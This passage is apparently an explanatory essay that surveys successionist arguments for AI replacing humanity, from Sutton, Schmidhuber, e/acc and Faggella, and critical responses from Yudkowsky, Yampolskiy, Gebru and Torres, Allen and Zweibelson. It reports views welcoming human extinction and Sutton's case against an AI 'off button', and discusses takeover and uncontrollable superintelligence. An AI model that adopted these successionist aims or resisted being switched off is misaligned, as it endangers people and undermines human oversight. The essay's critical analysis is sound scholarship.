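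In September 2025 he explained his reasoning to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*. It has four steps:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

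He concluded that succession, either to AI or to humans augmented with AI, is inevitable.

The first step is weaker than the argument needs, because countries can agree to stop a technology without agreeing about everything else. All of them have ratified the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, though it helped that substitutes were available and that the chemicals offered no military advantage. The fourth step is doubtful among humans, since the cleverest people seldom run countries. But humans have power over chimpanzees, and the gap between a superintelligence and a human might be more like that one. Even if all four steps are right, augmented humans could be the successors, so Sutton hasn't shown that humanity must die out.

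He also wants people to be proud of succession. He ranks designed minds with dust, stars and life among the great stages of the universe. He told Patel that parents can make an intelligent child without understanding how its mind works, whereas people will understand the minds they design and so can change them. That doesn't describe the AI of 2026 very well, because developers train their systems instead of designing them part by part, and can explain only some of what happens inside. In this respect current AI is closer to what de Garis expected, a machine too complex for its makers to understand.

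The Journal essay's author asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity. Sutton answered that there is nothing sacred about human DNA and that most species eventually go extinct. If humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, he said, "I think it would be OK." It is hard to see how anyone could establish that condition. When Patel suggested giving AIs good values, Sutton asked whether there are any universal values that everyone can agree on. If there are none, nobody can say which universe is best, or that humans are preventing it.

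Sutton also told Patel that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people. If followed, this principle rules out extermination. But it is hard to reconcile with his claim that succession is inevitable, because an inevitable change will happen even to people who don't want it. He considers it aggressive to insist that the future develop in a particular way, yet a company that builds a superintelligence decides much of the future for everyone else.

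Like Moravec and Minsky, Sutton compares AIs to children. He asked the Journal's writer whether parents would want a button that turned a child off for doing the wrong thing. They wouldn't, but parents can do without one partly because no child can overpower the rest of the world and the police can deal with one who grows up violent. A superintelligence might be able to overpower the world, and the police might not be able to stop it. Patel objected that the Nazis were human too, so kinship alone is no reason to hand over power.

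Sutton hasn't softened his position since then. In the abstract of his February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, he calls for people to embrace AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure" and to avoid centralised control based on fear.

### Schmidhuber's path to complexity

Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, helped invent a type of neural network called long short-term memory, which companies later used for speech recognition and translation. In interviews since the 2010s he has urged people not to regard humans as the crown of creation. He sees civilisation as an important step, but not the last, on the universe's path towards greater complexity. He expects self-copying robot factories to spread through the solar system and their descendants to settle the galaxy, with little human involvement.

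He told the Guardian in 2017 that AIs would give people about as much attention as people give ants. He meant this partly as reassurance, because he thinks beings are mostly interested in others like themselves, with whom they compete or cooperate. But AIs with no interest in people could still harm them, just as builders with no interest in ants pour concrete over their nests.

Schmidhuber argues that ambitious AIs will leave the Earth because it receives so little of the Sun's energy. Tsiolkovsky made the same point about energy in the 1920s, but anyone can work it out from the Earth's size and distance from the Sun, so the similarity is not evidence that Schmidhuber got the idea from him.

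### The will of the universe

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on Twitter in 2022 as a pun on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Know Your Meme dates the first long definition, by a user called swarthy, to 31 May. On 10 July Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published a fuller statement, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Beff Jezos turned out to be Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computers.

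The two men start from a theory by the physicist Jeremy England, in which matter tends to rearrange itself to capture energy from its surroundings and release it in a less useful form. They infer that the universe favours futures in which more of this happens. Life does it by reproducing, and intelligence does it better by finding patterns that lead to new resources. They regard capitalism as a form of intelligence that does it on the scale of a civilisation. They therefore want people to follow the "will of the universe" and speed up the process.

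But we can't derive what we should want from a theory about what matter tends to do. A forest fire uses up energy far faster than the trees would have, but people don't consider that an achievement. One reader replied to the post with a story about a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because the universe will recycle her nutrients. To avoid such conclusions, Beff Jezos and bayeslord have to value intelligence for its own sake, in which case the physics adds nothing to their argument.

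"Notes on e/acc principles and tenets" states that effective accelerationism (e/acc) has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", the material that living minds run on. It calls for consciousness to move into machines and spread to the stars. It doesn't say what should happen to people who stay behind, so it neither endorses nor forbids their deaths. It lists the physicist Jeremy England and the philosopher Nick Land among its influences, but not Hugo de Garis or any Russian cosmist.

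They also dismiss the worry that unconscious "zombie" machines might inherit the universe, because they think such machines would lose to conscious ones. But chess programs have beaten the best human players for about twenty years, and hardly anyone thinks the programs are conscious.

Another of their principles gives humans some protection. They oppose heavy regulation partly because a more varied population can adapt faster. By that reasoning, a civilisation that loses its only biological intelligence becomes less adaptable, and it can't easily get that intelligence back.

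The "e/acc" label has spread well beyond people who hold these views. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the investor Marc Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up programme Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile. Many people who use the label may simply want AI companies to face fewer rules.

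### Prisco on futurists and cosmists

In December 2023, Giulio Prisco wrote in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* that he had looked for reasons not to call himself an e/acc and had found none. By 2024 he had found one in Land's version of history, an engine "indifferent to people's hopes and sufferings". Prisco wanted an e/acc "with a human face", and argued that people are part of the universe, so their will is part of its will. That is a good answer to Land, but it also applies to people who want to stop AI, whose proposals Prisco calls ridiculous.

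Prisco compares e/acc with two movements from a century earlier, Italian futurism and Russian cosmism. Futurism's founder, Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, celebrated speed and machines. Following the writer Riccardo Campa, Prisco calls futurism a direct precursor of transhumanism and so of e/acc. At least one link is documented, since Andreessen quotes Marinetti's manifesto in his own. Prisco considers Russian cosmism very similar to e/acc but with a mystical, almost religious side. He doesn't show that anyone in e/acc had read the Russian cosmists.

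The likeness is also limited. In his 1909 manifesto Marinetti glorified war and wanted to destroy the museums, while Fedorov wanted armies to make rain and put a museum at the centre of his plan to raise the dead. Fedorov called progress hell, and a movement that welcomes new forms of intelligence pushing out old ones is close to what he meant by progress.

The Extropians, a group of futurists, are a more plausible connection. Hal Finney described de Garis's forecast on their mailing list in 1997. Prisco was one of them and sees e/acc as an updated version of their philosophy, and Verdon named his company Extropic. But these links show only that de Garis's ideas circulated among people with similar interests.

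### Passing on the flame

Faggella wants humanity to build what he calls a worthy successor, an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would rather have it shape the future than do so themselves. He hosts an interview series on the question, and its thirtieth episode is *Benjamin Bratton*. In September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium in New York, where Vox found people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. He told them that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and compared it to a flame that humanity carries. He asked whether people shouldn't let AI carry the flame if it could take it further.

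The torch comparison gives no reason for humans to disappear, since lighting a second torch doesn't put out the first. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) counts Faggella among the successionists who explicitly oppose human torment and destruction, though his position allows other beings to replace humanity. His standard could also justify a long delay, because nobody could show that a successor was worthy without a reliable test for machine consciousness, which doesn't yet exist.

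At the symposium, a researcher from a major AI company told Vox's reporter that it would be okay if humans didn't survive at all, because AIs had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them. A library also preserves human writing, but that would be little comfort if everyone who could read it had died.

Some philosophers who care about experience propose sharing resources instead. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom consider digital minds that get far more well-being than humans from the same resources. They discuss a compromise in which these minds receive 99.99 per cent of resources and humans 0.01 per cent. *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026) criticises their paper and compares the human share to a terrarium. But 0.01 per cent of the Milky Way would be at least ten million stars, far more than humans have now. The difficulty would be making sure that the digital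 minds kept to the bargain.

Way of the Future, the engineer Anthony Levandowski's attempt to found a religion, came closer to de Garis's hope for a god that people could build. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* dates it to 2015 and describes the group as devoted to the "realization, acceptance, and worship" of a godhead based on AI. Levandowski hoped that the machine would look after people as respected elders. He may have reached the idea of an AI god independently of de Garis.

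### How many researchers agree

No survey seems to cover whether AI researchers would accept the replacement of humanity. The largest survey of their opinions, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace 2024), collected forecasts from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Between 38 and 51 per cent of them gave at least a one in ten chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. These forecasts do not show whether the researchers would object to such an outcome.

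The AI researcher Andrew Critch estimates that about 5 per cent of AI professionals think AI will be fitter for survival and that humans should embrace this and "just go extinct", according to AI Frontiers. He estimates that about 10 per cent think AI will be morally superior and that the universe will be better off if it replaces people entirely. These figures are his own guesses, not poll results, and the two groups may overlap.

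The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who works at Microsoft, has heard such ideas at many dinners and parties with AI researchers. He told the Journal that few people hold them but that those who do are in very influential positions. His impression could overstate their number, because people who talk about extinction over dinner are memorable, or understate it, because others may keep quiet to protect their jobs. After posting his views on AI philosophy, Michael Druggan announced that he no longer worked at xAI.

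An anonymous survey could settle much of this if it had separate questions about losing control to AI, risking extinction, and accepting certain extinction. Critch's first category combines a forecast that AI will be fitter than humans with a willingness to die out, and many researchers might agree with only the forecast.

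## How safety researchers, scholars and political opponents responded

Few people have answered de Garis directly. AI safety researchers share much of his fear of superhuman machines, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best known, thinks a machine that exterminated humanity would probably leave almost nothing of value behind. Scholars of religion and critics of Silicon Valley have been more interested in where such ideas come from. Some political opponents of AI treat de Garis's statements as useful evidence because he admits to views they suspect other AI builders of hiding.

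### Yudkowsky before he changed his mind

Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI theorist who later co-founded the Singularity Institute, started out much closer to the Cosmists than to the Terrans. At 17, he wrote in *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), a post announcing two web pages, that the "Interim Meaning of Life" was to reach the Singularity as fast as possible. He used "the Singularity" to mean the arrival of minds smarter than any human, after which nobody can foresee events.

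At first he was sure that such minds would be ethical and that he would therefore survive. By September 1998 he was no longer sure that ethical minds would let him live. In a mailing-list post, *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he accepted that ethical superhuman minds might take people apart for spare atoms, and asked whether it was so horrible if humanity died "giving birth to something greater". He added that odds anywhere between 0 and 90 per cent hardly affected his commitment.

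Yudkowsky's position comes close to the ranking de Garis published three years later, but Yudkowsky didn't claim that leaving the machines unbuilt would be worse than extinction. He argued that humanity will certainly be dead in a billion years, so some generation has to face the choice and there is no point in putting it off. That is a poor reason to hurry, because death is worth delaying even when it is inevitable.

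He also argued that building superintelligence must be right, and later reconstructed the argument in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, on the website Read the Sequences. If life has no meaning, the argument went, all outcomes are equally good and no choice matters, so people can ignore that case. If life has meaning, humans have failed to work out what it is and need a superintelligence to tell them. If the superintelligence then killed everyone, either that would be right, or nothing would be right and nobody would have grounds to complain.

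The first step is valid arithmetic. Let p be the probability that some outcomes really are better than others, and D the difference that building the machine makes if so. The expected gain is

pD + (1 − p) × 0 = pD,

which is positive whenever D is, however small p may be. The mistake comes at the end, where Yudkowsky left out a machine that kills everyone even though this is wrong.

In December 1998, Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence might recognise what is good without being moved to do it, as some clever but wicked people do. He wanted its builders to give it strong moral drives, including a high value on human survival. In his reply, Yudkowsky (1998) called it immoral to ensure that the machines would be kind to humans, and compared doing so to torturing children to death. He feared that a rigid definition of "human" could keep people alive forever while forbidding them to change,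 and that any error in the programmed values might grow as the machine developed. He wanted the machine to look for correct answers instead. But it would need some standard for recognising a correct answer, and its builders could get that standard wrong too.

A science-fiction story he was trying to write finally changed his mind. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he recalls that the plot needed a physical effect that forced the future into a narrow range of outcomes. He noticed that natural selection and human intelligence also do this, and that nothing about such a process determines which outcomes it aims for, so a builder could give it any goal. He concluded that his own 1997 design would "pointlessly wipe out the human species" and convert everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

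### "Value Is Fragile"

In *Value is Fragile* (January 2009), also on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky argued more generally that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals shaping it reliably inherit the details of human morality. He counted the standards people use to revise their morals among those details, so his argument allows moral opinions to change.

His main example is boredom. People want new experiences for their own sake, but a mind without that wish would try things only to find the best one, then repeat it. If it had a million hour-long experiences to choose from, it could try them all in about 114 years and spend the next billion years on its favourite. He also imagines a mind that enjoys the feeling of discovery without discovering anything, and another that makes real discoveries but feels nothing.

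How fragile value is depends on how its parts combine. A good future might need, say, consciousness, enjoyment, variety, contact with reality and free choice, each scored from 0 to 1. A future that scores 1 on four of these and 0 on the fifth is worth 0.8 if its worth is the average of the scores, but nothing if its worth is their product. Yudkowsky thinks at least two parts of human value behave like factors in a product, though not every part does. Consciousness is a convincing case, but boredom is less so, because someone who cares only about happiness would consider a billion years of identical bliss extremely good.

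Yudkowsky would be glad of a galaxy full of beings who look nothing like people and whose pleasures he could never share, so a Cosmist can't dismiss his argument as attachment to the human body. He denies only that such a galaxy will appear by itself. De Garis wants artilects to travel among the stars, discover new laws of nature and create their own equivalent of Beethoven's Ninth, all things that a curious human admires. Yudkowsky's standard example of a mind that doesn't care about them is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. By de Garis's reckoning, an asteroid that used 10⁵² bits a second to plan paperclip production would still be worth 10³⁶ people.

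The Cosmist reply is that humans can't judge such a mind, so the paperclips may matter in a way no human could understand. But as with the artilects' symphonies, a Cosmist who says this can't know that the paperclips are worth anyone's life. People can also know something about a mind's aims without matching its abilities, just as a beginner who can't follow a grandmaster's plan still knows that he is trying to win.

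Another possible reply is the young Yudkowsky's view that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is really good. Bostrom's objection still applies, because a mind could discover what is good without caring about it.

Some of Yudkowsky's readers thought he had overstated his case, because an alien civilisation that owed nothing to human morals might still contain friendship and art. In *What is human morals and metamorals?*, a LessWrong page of comments on the essay, one reader argued that evolution can't work on indestructible beings, so every naturally evolved creature must be fragile and come to value protecting itself. This might encourage de Garis, who planned to evolve his machines, but a creature such as a crocodile can protect itself well without caring what happens to people.

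"Almost nothing of worth" is therefore probably too strong a claim about every mind without human ancestors. To answer de Garis, though, Yudkowsky needs only the weaker claim that intelligence alone doesn't bring good aims. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published a book whose title states their practical conclusion, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He agrees with the Terrans that nobody should build superhuman AI for now, though he doesn't object in principle to minds greater than human ones.

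### LessWrong readers and Yampolskiy

Readers of LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, also argued about de Garis himself in 2010 and 2011. One asked whether de Garis had justified his prediction of billions of deaths, and thought it sounded more like storytelling than forecasting. Another called the idea silly, saying Luddites had never had much power and weren't usually warlike. He expected bigger green movements and demands to tax the "techno-rich" instead. He also accused de Garis of playing up the end of the world to attract funding for his machines, and said the Singularity Institute was doing the same.

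The storytelling charge applies to the secret asteroid colony, which de Garis himself labelled speculation. It applies less well to his argument that whoever strikes first gains an advantage when time to act is running out. A reader who admitted he hadn't read the book agreed that "storytelling" was probably a reasonable description. He then independently raised much the same argument by asking what an Israeli prime minister should do on learning that an Iranian AI was likely to start improving itself out of control within two months.

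The prediction about green movements has held up fairly well, since much of the opposition to AI in 2026 concerns electricity, the environment and jobs. The accusation about funding is weaker. De Garis did seek publicity, but telling the public that his research may exterminate them is an unlikely way to raise money, and his motives have no bearing on whether the forecast is right. Hal Finney's remark in 1997 that the machines had some way to go was more relevant, because it addressed the technology.

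The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy interviewed de Garis for 90 minutes, and Lifeboat Foundation summarised the interview in June 2026. Yampolskiy is known for arguing that people will never be able to control a superintelligence reliably. De Garis likewise doubts that anyone can guarantee long-term control over machines that keep improving themselves. He still expects computing to go far beyond today's limits, perhaps as far as "femtotech", machinery on the scale of the atomic nucleus, which nobody knows how to build.

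Yampolskiy and de Garis both doubt that people could control superintelligence, but they draw different conclusions. Yampolskiy thinks people should not build it, while de Garis, according to Lifeboat Foundation, remains torn because he still admires the grandeur of minds beyond the human. Better evidence about control wouldn't settle their disagreement. Proof that control is impossible would give Yampolskiy his reason to stop but leave de Garis as torn as before.

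### Salvation, and who receives it

De Garis called Cosmism a religion for scientists. The religion scholar Robert Geraci made the fullest study of such religious themes in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He argued that popular books by Moravec, Kurzweil and other roboticists and futurists repeat the pattern of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In that pattern, believers feel trapped in a corrupt world, expect a perfect one to replace it soon, and hope to live there in purified bodies. In Moravec's version, the mortal body is the flawed thing, and an uploaded mind enters a heaven made of computation. Geraci also thought that such promises helped researchers win prestige and support.

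The pattern fits Moravec better than de Garis. In the Book of Revelation, the faithful may die, but God raises them. De Garis keeps the final battle and the god but omits the rescue, since the artilects may kill the Cosmists along with everyone else. Cyborgists are the exception, because they hope to become gods themselves. Fedorov stayed much closer to the Christian story but thought people could avert its ending by working together.

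A hope that resembles a religious one isn't necessarily false. Surgeons can restore sight, for example, which the Gospels also promised. Geraci's comparison is most useful as a warning that people who badly want to be saved may accept a weak forecast of when it will happen.

In *Cyborg*, published in the religion and science journal *Zygon*, Geertsema (2006) objected to the philosophy behind the idea that the difference between humans and machines no longer matters. He argued that people who hold this view claim the authority of science for an interpretation of science that assumes nature is all there is. He also thought that their deepest convictions contradict traditional Christianity. The first objection doesn't require Christian faith. De Garis can't show that an asteroid would be worth more than a person by using physics to calculate how many bits it could process.

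Geertsema's references include a lecture on artificial brains and "species dominance" that de Garis gave in Utrecht in April 2001. Academic philosophers seem to have engaged with de Garis very little beyond citations like this, although he published his 1990 paper in a philosophy journal, *Revue Internationale de Philosophie*, and later tried to interest Peter Singer in the subject. Kahane's work on cosmic insignificance and Williams's defence of loyalty to humanity are both relevant to de Garis's argument, but neither was written in reply to him.

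One likely reason for philosophers' silence about de Garis is that he wrote mainly for the public and never explained why worth should rise in proportion to processing speed. Shulman and Bostrom offer clearer premises for a philosopher who wants to test the idea that better minds could replace people. If the silence is a judgement at all, it is a judgement on how de Garis argued, and it doesn't settle whether somebody else could argue the same position well.

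### TESCREAL and "pro-extinctionism"

In April 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, a former co-leader of Google's ethical AI team, and the philosopher Émile Torres published a paper on what they call the TESCREAL bundle: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They use "cosmism" to mean the modern version that Goertzel set out in his manifesto. Gebru and Torres argue that people with these overlapping beliefs started and paid for much of the race to build AGI, and that the beliefs descend from twentieth-century eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley is an important link, because he popularised the word "transhumanism" and was president of the British Eugenics Society.

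They also make an engineering argument for caution that doesn't depend on the history of eugenics. Testers can check whether a system with a definite job does that job safely, but they can't do the same for a system that is supposed to do everything.

The history suggests a link between cosmism and eugenics, but the evidence is mixed. Tsiolkovsky's plans for breeding better people were plainly eugenic, and de Garis, like the eugenicists, ranks lives by intelligence. But Fedorov wanted to resurrect everyone who had ever died, regardless of intelligence, which is nearly the opposite of eugenic selection. An idea's origins can also explain why people find it attractive without showing that it is wrong.

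Critics of the TESCREAL label have objected mainly to how it groups several movements together. In a 2023 reply to an earlier version of the argument, Eli Sennesh and James Hughes complained that it erased left-wing and democratic transhumanists. Ozy Brennan argued in the magazine *Asterisk* in 2024 that Gebru and Torres had grouped together people who disagree about many things. Yudkowsky and Goertzel belong under different letters of the acronym, and Yudkowsky's allies thought Goertzel's research might kill everyone.

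Gebru and Torres can fairly reply that both men expect wonderful things from superhuman AI if it goes well, and disagree mostly about the danger. But the acronym doesn't distinguish people who would accept human extinction from people who have spent decades trying to prevent it, because it puts both in the same category.

In *Human Extinction* (2023), Torres distinguishes terminal extinction, in which the species dies out for good, from final extinction, in which it also leaves no successors. De Garis can accept terminal extinction for the sake of artilects, but even he would consider final extinction a disaster. In later articles, Torres calls people in Silicon Valley who would welcome terminal extinction "pro-extinctionists" and warns that a promise to prevent "human extinction" may mean little if the speaker counts machine descendants as human. Kurzweil's very broad use of "human" shows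 that this worry is justified.

The label is ambiguous because it can cover both a person who would let machines kill all eight billion people and a person who merely wouldn't mind if people someday stopped having children, which might harm no one.

### Opponents on the right and in the military

The American writer Joe Allen covers transhumanism for *War Room*, Steve Bannon's political programme. In his book *Dark Aeon* (2023), he attacks transhumanism as a war against humanity. In *Countdown to Gigadeath*, an essay he posted as joebot, he calls de Garis's future the most gruesome that any transhumanist offers, and "also the most honest". He quotes de Garis's claim that extermination by artilects would dwarf the crimes of the Nazis, Stalin and Mao, because nobody would be left to mourn. He then quotes de Garis's hope that humanity, or part of it, will "go Cosmist" anyway, and adds little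 comment of his own.

He doesn't quite fit de Garis's idea of a Terran. He describes himself as agnostic about superhuman AI and expects the technology to disappoint its promoters, as technology usually does. Most of his complaints are about powers companies and armies already have, such as surveillance, drones and control over what people read. He also thinks a nuclear war with Russia or China is as likely as an artilect war.

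Allen's least convincing suggestion is that de Garis matters mainly for his influence on China, where he worked from 2006 to 2010. Allen quotes Huang Tiejun, dean of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, who told a conference that humans evolve too slowly and asked why anyone should wait for superintelligence. Huang sounds like a Cosmist, but so do Sutton and Schmidhuber, and Allen gives no evidence that Huang got the idea from de Garis.

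De Garis expected people with Allen's fears to end up plotting a coup. In October 2025, Bannon instead joined the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in signing a public statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported it, so the demand is more conditional than the Terrans'.

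Ben Zweibelson (2026) shares many of the Terrans' fears but wants what he calls the Free World to reach AGI first, because he thinks an authoritarian state might use it to destroy all opposition. He directs a strategy group at US Space Command but wrote his article, *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, for Marine Corps University Press in a personal capacity. He doesn't discuss de Garis, and he sorts opinion into three tribes. "Boomers" deny that AI will ever be more than a tool, "doomers" expect catastrophe, and "groomers" believe that careful preparation can make superhuman AI a blessing.

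Zweibelson also forecasts war, but his reasoning differs from de Garis's. The game theorist Anatol Rapoport used the term "eschatological" for the belief that history leads to a final battle that ends all war. Zweibelson adapts this to AI as "techno-eschatology". He warns that a country about to achieve AGI may be vulnerable only for the short time before it can use the technology, so a rival might be tempted to launch a nuclear first strike. De Garis's Terrans also have only a limited time in which to strike.

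Zweibelson opens with a story in which American and Chinese AGIs, which cannot harm humans directly, wreck each other's systems in 2030 and throw the world back to the seventeenth century. He doesn't estimate the deaths, but seventeenth-century farms fed only about half a billion people. Most of today's eight billion would probably starve, which would be gigadeath without any direct attack on humans.

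His remedy is a longer American lead over China. He thinks three to six months might be too little, while a year or two could leave time to make the technology safer, and he recommends secrecy, sanctions and export controls to extend the lead. The extra time would be valuable, but by his own reasoning about first strikes, if China saw itself falling two years behind, it would have more reason to attack. Secrecy would also make it harder for Washington to show China that it had nothing to fear.
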